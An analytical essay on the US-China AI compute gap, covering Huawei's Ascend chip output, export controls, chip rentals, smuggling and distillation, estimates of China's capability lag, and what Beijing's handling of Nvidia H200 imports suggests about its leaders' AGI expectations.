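Utilisation is harder to measure. Chips sit idle until data arrives from memory or from other chips, and good software shortens the delay. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and it went back to Nvidia. If Huawei's chips achieved three-quarters of the utilisation of Nvidia's, the 26-fold gap on paper would be about 35-fold in practice.

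Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. Its current system links 384, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and it plans to ship one with 8,192 by the end of 2026. In a system that large, distant chips share connections that can become congested, so it works well only if the software keeps most traffic between nearby chips. Chinese laboratories could help Huawei improve that software, since they have a strong incentive to use scarce chips efficiently.

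### Export controls since 2019

America restricts China's access to finished chips, the machines that make them and the memory they need. The restrictions on machines came first. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon with light. The American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of these machines to China since 2019, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches global problems, including AI risks.

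In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) describes how the Biden administration then tightened the rules every year. It closed loopholes for chips modified to fall just under the limits and negotiated similar controls with Japan and the Netherlands. In December 2024 the US banned sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use.

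Since then America has both tightened and loosened its controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, which the Trump administration rescinded in May. Tighter controls on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, interrupted the company's official exports to China. In January 2026 America began to consider exports of the more powerful H200 case by case, though Beijing discouraged companies from buying it. By November Chinese companies also faced restrictions on remotely using advanced chips in other countries.

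### Making chips without the best machines

Huawei designs its Ascend chips and increasingly relies on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to produce them. ASML's best chipmaking machines use extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength can print fine lines in a single exposure. SMIC has only older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. To print similarly fine lines, SMIC has to split the pattern into several exposures and align each one precisely with the last. According to TrendForce (2025), this probably lowers yield, the share of chips that work, and makes it hard to match American chips on cost.

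SMIC's best process in mass production still fits half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the process Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC also takes longer to make chips. JP Morgan estimates that it needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, while TSMC takes about three months for comparable processes, according to Tom's Hardware.

Public figures for SMIC's yield are scarce. 3DTested, a trade site, considers a scenario in which fewer than half of the Ascend dies work. (A die is a single piece of silicon, and most recent Ascend chips contain two large ones.) The size of the die matters a great deal. If defects are spread evenly over the wafer, yield falls exponentially with area:

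yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × die area)

Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank its dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C chip to about 400 in the newer Ascend 950 because smaller dies are less likely to contain defects. If half of the larger dies worked, about 66% of the smaller ones would work at the same defect density. Huawei would also get more dies from each wafer, but each would have less room for circuits.

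Memory is probably an even tighter limit. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory dies placed beside the processor, with thousands of tiny connections between them. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before the ban of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, is only beginning to mass-produce its own.

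Huawei has designed its chips around this shortage. A language model first processes the user's prompt, which needs a lot of calculation, and then generates its answer piece by piece, which needs fast memory. Huawei makes one version of the Ascend 950 for processing prompts, with slower memory that is easier to obtain, and another for generating answers, with high-bandwidth memory.

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek disagrees, and considered advanced manufacturing capacity the main bottleneck until 2028. He told investors that Chinese chips were only two years behind and that their hardware and software were fine, according to UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*. His claim about the software is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's failed training run, unless Huawei has since fixed the problems.

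SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC's advanced capacity will be 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, enough for tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if SMIC made nothing else. This suggests that factories are not the tightest limit. But phone makers want the same production lines, and so does Cambricon, another Chinese designer, which hopes to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Liang may therefore be right that a laboratory can't get enough chips from SMIC, even if memory limits Huawei's total output more.

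### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei shipped about 507,000 AI chips in 2024 and was on course for 805,000 in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis figures in The Decoder. Huawei could ship more chips than Chinese factories could make at the time because it was using up a stockpile of more than 2.9 million dies that TSMC had made.

Estimates for 2026 range from several hundred thousand chips to about 1.5 million. The low end comes from Huawei's plan, reported by Bloomberg in 2025, to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend range (IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*). At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would make at most about 800,000 chips. The plan included dies already in stock (Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*). The Wall Street Journal later reported about 1.5 million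 chips, the same as Epoch AI's median estimate.

The 1.5 million chips would provide less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia's output, or at most 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's range. Only about 240,000 of them would have high-bandwidth memory made in China. About 750,000 would use the slower memory, and roughly 510,000 would depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies had stockpiled or smuggled.

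UDN reports that Chinese chipmakers aim to raise advanced production from about 30,000 wafers a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. The starting point is uncertain, since SemiAnalysis had put SMIC's capacity alone at 45,000 by the end of 2025. More wafers won't help much unless memory production also grows. Epoch AI expects that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million, still far below Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

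### Foreign data centres, smuggling and distillation

Chinese companies have made up part of the shortage with American chips. 80,000 Hours expects these chips to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power at the end of 2027. Epoch AI finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of compute in China, at least on paper. The two figures seem to conflict, probably because 80,000 Hours includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

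Some purchases are legal, including the more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that Chinese companies bought in 2026. These cards are normally used for games and design, and they fall just below the export limits. Renting has been the largest channel. Tencent rents top chips from the American company Oracle, ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, and most of the other rented chips are in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. American rules generally allowed such rentals, according to Epoch AI's study of smuggling, but the government restricted them in late 2026.

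Smuggling is harder to measure because nobody records it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Trade records give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

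Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, also saves compute. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, says many companies do this legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling another company's models without permission. Helen Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts to collect data from its models. Anthropic also claims that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months.

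These figures come from a competitor that wants stricter rules, and the number of messages doesn't measure how much the Chinese models improved. According to a Fudan University analysis, American politicians have turned a neutral technique into a matter of theft and national security. Even if that is right, a laboratory short of compute gains from copying with or without permission.

### How large is the American lead in compute?

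80,000 Hours estimates that America has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Other estimates of existing compute are lower. Customs and production data collected by Epoch AI show that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in America and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven. Bernstein, a research firm, also put the ratio at about seven for 2025, according to UDN. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that put America's share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74% and China's at 14%, a ratio of about five.

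The Federal Reserve's (2026) data stop in July 2025, before much of the recent American construction. It also treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because it counted only verified systems, so the true ratio at that time may have been below five.

Counting chips by location can also give different results from counting them by owner, since American companies have data centres abroad. But even if American companies owned every chip outside China, Epoch AI's data would imply a ratio of only nine. So the 16-fold figure probably rests on a lower estimate of China's stock or gives less weight to its weaker chips. None of these national totals fully measures the computing power Chinese laboratories can use. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*, for example, tracks ownership, so it wouldn't count a Malaysian cluster rented to ByteDance as Chinese.

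America's lead over China is wider in new production of AI computing power than in existing compute. 80,000 Hours estimates that America makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China each year. America's lead in existing compute will therefore probably grow, unless China can keep getting chips from abroad.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The usual measure of the capability lag is how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is today.

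| Source | Lag | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 6.5 months | The best Chinese and American models of 2026, across dozens of tests |
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Models from 2023 to 2025 on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
| CAISI | about 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 |
| scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, on an estimated Epoch Capabilities Index score |
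| scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | The same model on the Artificial Analysis index |

Epoch AI's index combines results from many tests on one scale. It estimates each test's difficulty and slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability, and then the ability that best explains each model's results. A model therefore gains little from doing well only on easy tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used its own set of tests.

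In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) explains that Kimi K3 looked so much closer to the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis index because 58% of the index consists of short programming tasks and work by AI agents, and Kimi K3 is especially good at both. It did much worse on difficult mathematics.

Some measures show almost no gap between American and Chinese models. The Next Web (2026) reports a Stanford University finding that the leading American model was less than three percentage points ahead in March 2026. That model scored 1,503 on Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and ByteDance's best model scored 1,464. The percentage seems to come from dividing the 39-point difference by about 1,500, which means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the American model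 would win about 56% of direct comparisons. That lead is small, but Arena measures which answers people prefer, and voters may not be able to tell which of two models is better at difficult science.

Catching up can take longer than the backward-looking lag suggests. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after its April release, because American models were improving faster. All these comparisons also depend on when companies release their models, and scaling01 thought American companies were holding back stronger ones. OpenAI and Anthropic released new flagships in September, so the July figures may now be too favourable to China.

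### How long a delay should the shortage cause?

Suppose the compute for America's largest training runs grows by a factor *g* each year, and China always has 1/*r* as much. China will reach America's present level after *t* years, when *g* multiplied by itself *t* times equals *r*. This gives:

*t* = ln *r* / ln *g*

If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 16-fold shortfall means a delay of ln 16 / ln 5 = 2.77 / 1.61, or about 1.7 years. Fivefold growth is a reasonable assumption, since Epoch AI found that training compute for leading models outside China grew about 4.8-fold a year. The table shows how the delay changes with the size of the lead and the rate of growth.

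| American lead | Delay if compute grows 5-fold a year | Delay if it grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 times (Federal Reserve) | 1.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 7.2 times (Epoch AI, chips since 2022) | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 16 times (80,000 Hours) | 1.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 26 times (Epoch AI, Nvidia and Huawei output in 2026) | 2.0 years | 3.6 years |

The slower rate matters because the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Laboratories can increase their training compute faster than that only while they take a growing share of the world's chips. Once they can't, the same shortfall in compute will put China further behind in time, because America will take longer to move from one level of compute to the next.

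### Why the actual lag is shorter

Every delay in the table is longer than the observed lag of 6.5 months. If compute grows fivefold a year, that lag corresponds to only a 2.4-fold gap in compute. If America's compute lead really is 16-fold, Chinese laboratories must have other advantages worth as much as a nearly sevenfold increase in compute.

Epoch AI's table of models puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 4.4 times that of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, though it marks both figures as speculative. That difference is much smaller than the national totals suggest, partly because nobody uses a country's whole stock of chips to train one model. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading laboratories. American chips also serve far more customers, and several competing laboratories share the rest. A Chinese company can narrow the gap by concentrating its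 chips on one training run.

New methods also spread quickly. Knowing that something works saves a follower from running many failed experiments. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 in seven months, using limited public information. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes using several times less training compute. Epoch AI gives both examples but doubts that imitation is enough to close the whole gap.

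80,000 Hours reports that, on compute alone, researchers expect China to be about 13 months behind, compared with 21 months in the worked example. Methods shared by both countries help explain the difference. A 16-fold compute shortfall causes a 13-month delay if the effective compute behind the best models grows about 13-fold a year. That would happen if compute grew fivefold a year and better methods made each unit of it 2.6 times as useful every year in both countries.

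That leaves a difference of 6.5 months between the expected and observed lags. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models, an effect that 80,000 Hours compares to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. If so, distillation would explain the whole remaining difference, which seems too much because it would leave no role for the concentration of chips or Chinese laboratories' own improvements.

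Those improvements can be large. DeepSeek's R1 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than xAI's Grok 3, which came out a month later and used almost 90 times as much training compute. R1 is a reasoning model, so some of its ability comes from using more compute for each answer. Even allowing for that, training compute was a poor guide to which of the two models was better.

The observed lag could also understate the real one. Developers can train a model to do well on well-known tests, and scaling01 argues that these tests don't show that Chinese models reason less efficiently. American laboratories spend more time on safety testing before release, so their release dates make their progress look later than it was.

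### What compute decides besides the best model

The capability lag compares one copy of each model, but how much a country can use AI depends on how many copies it can run. An AI agent is a copy of a model working through a task. If two countries have equally good agents that need the same compute, the country with 16 times as much compute can run 16 times as many. This matters little for proving a few difficult theorems, but a great deal for writing software, searching computer systems for weaknesses or staffing a call centre. So a Chinese model that matches an American one six months later doesn't give China the same capacity to use AI as the US.

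Chinese chips are better suited to running models than to training them. Epoch AI assumes that the faster-memory version of Huawei's Ascend 950 costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia's chip provides about 3.4 times as much processing power per dollar, which is consistent with Goldman Sachs's estimate that Chinese chips need two to four times as much capital. But the two chips may provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar, and bandwidth often limits how fast a model generates text. This favours spreading existing AI through the economy, though Huawei still has far fewer chips to sell than Nvidia.

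Open release also reduces the compute that Chinese companies need, because anyone can download most leading Chinese models and some users run them on their own machines. DW credits China with an advantage in pricing and deployment. Besides compute, a factory or hospital needs good data, staff who trust the system and a task worth automating before it can use AI, and China may be ahead in some of these.

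Research speed depends on compute more directly. A lab with more chips can test more ideas at once and repeat experiments at a larger scale. Progress probably grows more slowly than compute, because labs usually test their most promising ideas first. But the benefit of extra chips could grow sharply if AI systems take over much of the research, since the number of chips would then limit how many of these systems a lab could run. In that case, China's chip shortage would slow the process that Liang hopes will lead to AGI.

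### Do the controls work?

The best evidence that export controls work is how hard Chinese companies try to get around them. They wouldn't rent chips in Norway, buy a million graphics cards or pay smugglers if domestic chips were as good and plentiful. Enforcement also seems to matter. After America threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries, so the total reduction was probably smaller.

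Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers and that compute is what limits their ability to keep up. It wants America to close the remaining loopholes and stop distillation. The company would benefit from weaker Chinese competition, but Liang, who has the opposite interest, also says a chip shortage is his industry's main constraint.

The case against controls is that they have given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Jordamøn argues that Chinese planners learned from every American reversal that they could not rely on American chips. By the time America offered the H200, China had set up the third phase of its Big Fund. Shanghai and other cities had also begun requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half of their chips from domestic suppliers. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Eric Xu, one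 of its leaders, says it now sells more AI chips in China than Nvidia does, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also thinks America should sell more chips to China to keep Chinese developers using American technology. His company would earn money from those sales, so he isn't a neutral judge either.

China's state chip fund was already investing heavily by 2018, so the export controls can't have created the country's desire for self-reliance. They probably sped up the effort by giving Huawei customers who would otherwise have preferred Nvidia. Those customers bring revenue and, just as important, find the faults in Huawei's software. But sales don't solve the manufacturing problem. Analysts cited by UDN think China will need at least ten years to match existing extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and the most pessimistic say fifty.

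Blocking sales of chipmaking machines limits how many good chips China can make, while blocking sales of chips reduces the compute that Chinese laboratories have now but increases demand for Huawei's products. America could in theory try to weaken Huawei by selling chips to China while still blocking machines. That would immediately give Chinese laboratories more compute, and it would not weaken Huawei if Beijing kept telling companies to buy domestic chips.

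Whether America should restrict China's access to compute depends partly on when powerful AI arrives. If AGI is possible by 2030, a few years of restricted compute could matter a great deal, and a strong Chinese chip industry in 2040 would come too late to change the result. If AGI is decades away, the temporary advantage is worth much less, and America may have given up a large market and helped create a lasting competitor.

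## Whether spending reveals what China's leaders believe about scaling

In 2026 China turned down most of the advanced AI chips America was willing to sell it. A shortage of chips can explain why China has fewer data centres than America, but not why it would refuse chips that would ease the shortage. In June 2026 Chris Miller, a Tufts University professor who studies the chip industry, argued that leaders who expected AGI would buy Nvidia's H200 chips and build more data centres. China's leaders were doing neither, which suggests they don't expect AGI.

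The argument assumes that AI depends on compute. Miller had said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* on the H20, an earlier Nvidia chip, that advanced AI has always needed a lot of advanced computing. A leader who agreed with him and expected AGI soon would consider chips one of the most valuable things China could buy. Here the state didn't have to pay, because Chinese companies wanted to buy the chips themselves.

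Events since June have strengthened the argument. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter mainland China, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. An H200 has about the same rated processing power as an H100, so the stockpile's AI computing power is roughly two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

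The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made an earlier version of the argument in *The State of Chinese AI* in November 2024, though he focused more on Chinese companies than on the government. The economist Scott Sumner had asked him whether low chip prices in Chinese wholesale markets reflected weak demand or smuggling. Gwern thought the main reason was weak demand. He guessed that mainland China had hundreds of thousands of H100s, scattered in small groups, but he saw no company with the will to assemble them for one huge training run. He thought that investors were cautious, entrepreneurs feared the Party, and copying American models was safer than trying something new. He therefore expected lifting the export controls to change little.

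Gwern called this an extreme case that he didn't hold very strongly, and invited readers to check it against later events. He was right that China would stay about six months behind. But chip prices, which prompted the discussion, now suggest the opposite. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. Tencent and Alibaba are also spending more cash than their businesses bring in. Weak demand from companies is no longer a good explanation for China's shortfall, so the government's choices matter more.

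### When a choice reveals a belief

Revealed preference means inferring what someone believes or wants from what they choose when they could have chosen otherwise. If a chip shortage limits China's spending, the total is weak evidence of what its leaders believe about scaling. Suppose China can get only enough chips to fill $100 billion of data centres a year. A leader with moderate faith in scaling wants to spend $150 billion and a strong believer wants to spend $500 billion, but both end up spending $100 billion. Spending would be lower only if the leader doubted scaling enough to want to spend less than $100 billion.

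A shortage can also change what someone who believes in scaling would choose. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, argues in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that Chinese laboratories have too few chips and too little capital to bet everything on scaling. Someone who fully accepts the scaling view could still agree with her, because the side with less compute is likely to lose a contest over it.

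Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes. The numbers in this example are invented. An analyst begins with a 30% probability that China's leaders believe in scaling and a 70% probability that they doubt it. She thinks doubters would have an 80% chance of keeping spending low. If believers would have only a 10% chance of doing so, the probability that the leaders believe in scaling, given that spending is low, is:

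(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.03 / 0.59 ≈ 5%

Now suppose the analyst learns how scarce chips are and decides that believers would have a 50% chance of keeping spending low. The result becomes:

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.15 / 0.71 ≈ 21%

The spending is the same in both cases, yet the second answer is four times the first. If leaders who believe in scaling and leaders who doubt it were equally likely to spend little, the analyst would learn nothing from low spending and stay at 30%. Disagreements about what China's budgets show are therefore mostly about what Chinese leaders who believed in scaling could and would have done.

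Analysts can also count the same evidence twice. The small number of data centres, the lack of very large clusters and the refusal of American chips all result partly from one policy on chips. An analyst who treated them as three independent signs that China's leaders doubt scaling would be far too confident in that conclusion.

It is also hard to know whose beliefs the spending reveals. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, while Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", according to Transformer. The companies' spending doesn't reveal his view. China's government has more control over its companies, but *America and China Are Racing to Different AI Futures* (2025), an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention, describes Chinese AI policy as the work of companies, academics and bureaucrats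 rather than of Xi alone. An official who refuses an import permit may be thinking about Huawei's sales and have no opinion on AGI.

### The H200 episode

The H200 is the best available test because Beijing had a real choice. Until December 2025, the H20 was the most powerful AI chip Nvidia could legally sell to China. The H200 is almost six times as powerful, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025), and no Chinese chip matches it for training models.

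On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China, with the American government taking 25%. Two days later, news broke that ByteDance and Alibaba had asked Nvidia about buying the chip and wanted to place large orders if Beijing agreed. Beijing had recently barred government-funded data centres and technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips. Officials now called in the largest companies and asked how many H200s they needed.

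David Sacks, then the White House's senior official for AI, had hoped the H200 sales would take customers from Huawei. By 12 December he thought China had recognized this plan. "They're rejecting our chips," he said (Eastland, 2025, *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance*). But Beijing hadn't decided. Nvidia told customers it hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 chips by mid-February, but as of 22 December Beijing had approved no purchases (Business Standard, 2025, *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February*).

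In mid-January 2026 the American government began to consider export licences case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Nvidia could send China no more than half as many chips as it sold to American customers for domestic use. An independent laboratory in America had to test the chips, which then incurred a 25% tariff. Chinese buyers had to follow export compliance procedures, including screening. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that Beijing agreed in the same month to admit several hundred thousand H200s.

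By mid-May America had cleared about ten companies to buy or distribute the chips, with each buyer limited to 75,000, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Reuters, which Engadget cites, reported that Beijing was responding to changes on the American side, but Reuters couldn't establish what those changes were.

America licensed more buyers over the following weeks. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible on 15 July. That month Chinese officials reportedly told leading AI companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, possibly under 200,000 in total. Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference, which means running trained models.

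The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200 chips. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that the two companies and Alibaba had received approval in January to buy more than 400,000, so these deliveries were about 5% of the total. The NDRC had to approve each purchase. By then America allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing wanted companies to keep most of them outside the mainland. The companies could use them in Hong Kong, where data-centre space and power are scarce, according to Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*.

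By early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and the other 600,000 were in Hong Kong. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China. It gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. It had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but that figure may include chips that hadn't reached the mainland.

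American licences covered nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. If "several" companies means five or six, Beijing openly let in 50,000 to 60,000 H200s, about 6% of the licensed total. Middlemen brought in some more indirectly.

### Why Beijing kept the chips out

Doubt about AGI can't by itself explain why Beijing kept the chips out. Chinese companies were ready to pay for them, and a government that only wanted AI in factories and hospitals would still need a great deal of compute to run it. Beijing must have had a separate reason for wanting the chips out, and doubt could only have made losing them seem less serious.

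The best explanation is that Beijing was protecting Chinese chipmakers. Sacks concluded this, and Beijing's detailed rules support him. In December officials considered making companies buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with each H200 order. In July they reserved the H200 for training, where Chinese chips are weak, and steered companies towards Chinese chips for inference, where those chips can compete. If officials had thought frontier training was pointless, they would have had little reason to make an exception for it.

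ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, according to CNA, which would cost over $35 billion at list prices. These cards are less powerful than the H200 and comply with American export rules, but some of them will probably do work that Huawei's chips could do. If Beijing lets them all in, it is protecting Huawei less strictly than its H200 rules suggest.

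Fear of dependence on America is closely related to protection, but the two motives can lead to different choices. A leader who mainly feared that America would cut off supplies might stockpile chips on the mainland, where America can't take them back. Chinese companies did this with foreign memory before the ban of December 2024. Beijing did the reverse with the H200, which suggests that it cared more about Huawei's sales. But stockpiling could also prolong dependence, because developers would keep writing software for Nvidia's chips and would need more of them later. Nvidia's sudden halt in November will have strengthened the case for independence, whichever motive mattered more.

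Beijing also reportedly worries that someone could tamper with the chips while they pass through America for testing. The concern may be sincere, but it isn't specific to the H200. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20 in July 2025, months before Trump announced the H200 arrangement. If Beijing were sure the chips were compromised, it would be unlikely to let ByteDance and Tencent train their best models on them. The concern explains the ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres much better than the limits on private companies.

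American conditions caused some of the delay, especially before the first licences, and the unexplained changes in the spring may have prolonged it. But neither can account for the 600,000 chips that had already reached Hong Kong. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET said that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

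Finally, Beijing may have refused the H200 to get a better offer. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* on Trump's decision, one speaker predicted that H200 sales would lead to sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, because China wants the best ones. If Beijing was bargaining, the refusal would mean the opposite of what Miller infers, since leaders who hold out for better chips want more compute. The clearest sign of bargaining would be Beijing quickly approving imports once America offered Blackwell chips, but America hasn't made that offer. The August deliveries are some evidence against this explanation, because Goel mentions no American concession and attributes them to Beijing's wish to keep Chinese laboratories competitive with American models such as Anthropic's Mythos 5.

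Whatever its motives, Beijing accepted slower AI progress now in return for a stronger chip industry later. A leader who expected AGI in 2029 would think this a bad trade, because the stronger industry would arrive too late, but one who expected it in 2040 might find it sensible. The next table therefore divides the 30% who believe in scaling into two groups, again using invented numbers.

| What the leaders think | Probability before | Chance that they would refuse most H200s | Probability after |
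|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling leads to AGI within about five years | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Scaling leads to AGI, but later | 20% | 60% | 19% |
| Scaling doesn't lead to AGI | 70% | 70% | 79% |

The refusal nearly rules out the first group but is little evidence against the second. Different numbers would change the results, but the pattern holds as long as patient believers and doubters have similar reasons to protect Huawei. Miller's argument is therefore strong evidence that China's leaders don't expect AGI within a few years, but much weaker evidence that they reject scaling.

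The refusal may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it seems, because Chinese companies could rent more advanced Nvidia chips abroad until November 2026. If Beijing still keeps the Hong Kong stockpile out after its companies lose that option, it will be giving up more compute, and its choice will be stronger evidence that it doesn't expect AGI soon.

### What China does with the chips it has

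In early 2025, ChinaTalk published an imaginary debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to build AGI, and a Skeptic. The Believer says China lacks huge clusters because export controls have kept the chips out. The Skeptic replies that China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000 chips, but spread them over many small sites that often stand idle. He concludes that what really holds China back is a lack of belief in AGI.

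This is a good test because a government can concentrate the chips it already has without importing any. But the Skeptic understates the difficulty. The million chips belonged to many companies and must have included several chip models, which can't readily share one training run. To build a giant cluster, a government would have had to take matching chips from companies that were using them.

A later case gives better evidence. In the leaked transcript of his meeting with investors, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek says he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model and received 16,000. According to Tom's Hardware, he put Huawei's total output for the year at about 750,000, so DeepSeek wanted about 27% of the supply and got about 2%. Scarcity limited the total, but it doesn't explain why one of the country's most admired laboratories got such a small share.

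Leaders racing to build AGI could have filled DeepSeek's order and left other buyers short. It isn't clear who allocated the chips, and Huawei may simply have wanted to keep many customers happy, but the government apparently didn't intervene. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the transcript.

The two sides also disagree about what the state's money is for. The Believer points to the Bank of China, which promised 1 trillion yuan of support for the AI industry over five years and named computing centres as a priority. The Skeptic answers that the money also covers robots, drones and new materials, and that state banks avoid risky bets. He adds that when the industry ministry invited projects on *tongyong* AI, it asked for data centres with only 1,024 chips. The Believer's other example, the state chip fund, is hard to interpret because China would want its own chips for economic and military reasons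 anyway.

ChinaTalk judges that the Skeptic won the debate, mainly because of the government's behaviour. It counts people as believers only if they expect AGI within years rather than decades, so its verdict is also about short timelines. The Skeptic's points about companies have dated quickly. He said no major Chinese AI start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, except DeepSeek, whose value was unknown. By mid-2026 DeepSeek was seeking investment at a valuation of about $71 billion. His points about the state have held up better, as Transformer still found no concerted attempt to centralise compute in 2026.

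### Other explanations for the overall pattern

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* that China's interest is spread across many technologies, including cars and energy, while America puts AI at the centre. Sheehan also says AI is now "far and away" the technology that China's leaders care about most, so the spread doesn't show indifference to AI.

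In *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan (2026) compares the AI+ initiative with China's Internet+ policy of 2015. He writes that nobody "won" the internet and that what mattered was who used it best. If leaders think of AI this way, they would probably keep funding fusion and railways even when AI advances quickly, build computing centres in step with user demand, and not mind much if America reaches some threshold first. Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would give any country a decisive advantage.

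Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economic think tank, believes Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most analysts realise. He calls them fast followers that expect American laboratories to solve the hard problems of security and of making AI do what people intend, and plan to build on the results. Yao Shunyu of Tencent has said Chinese teams can quickly copy a method once someone has shown it works, and often improve on it, as they did with electric vehicles.

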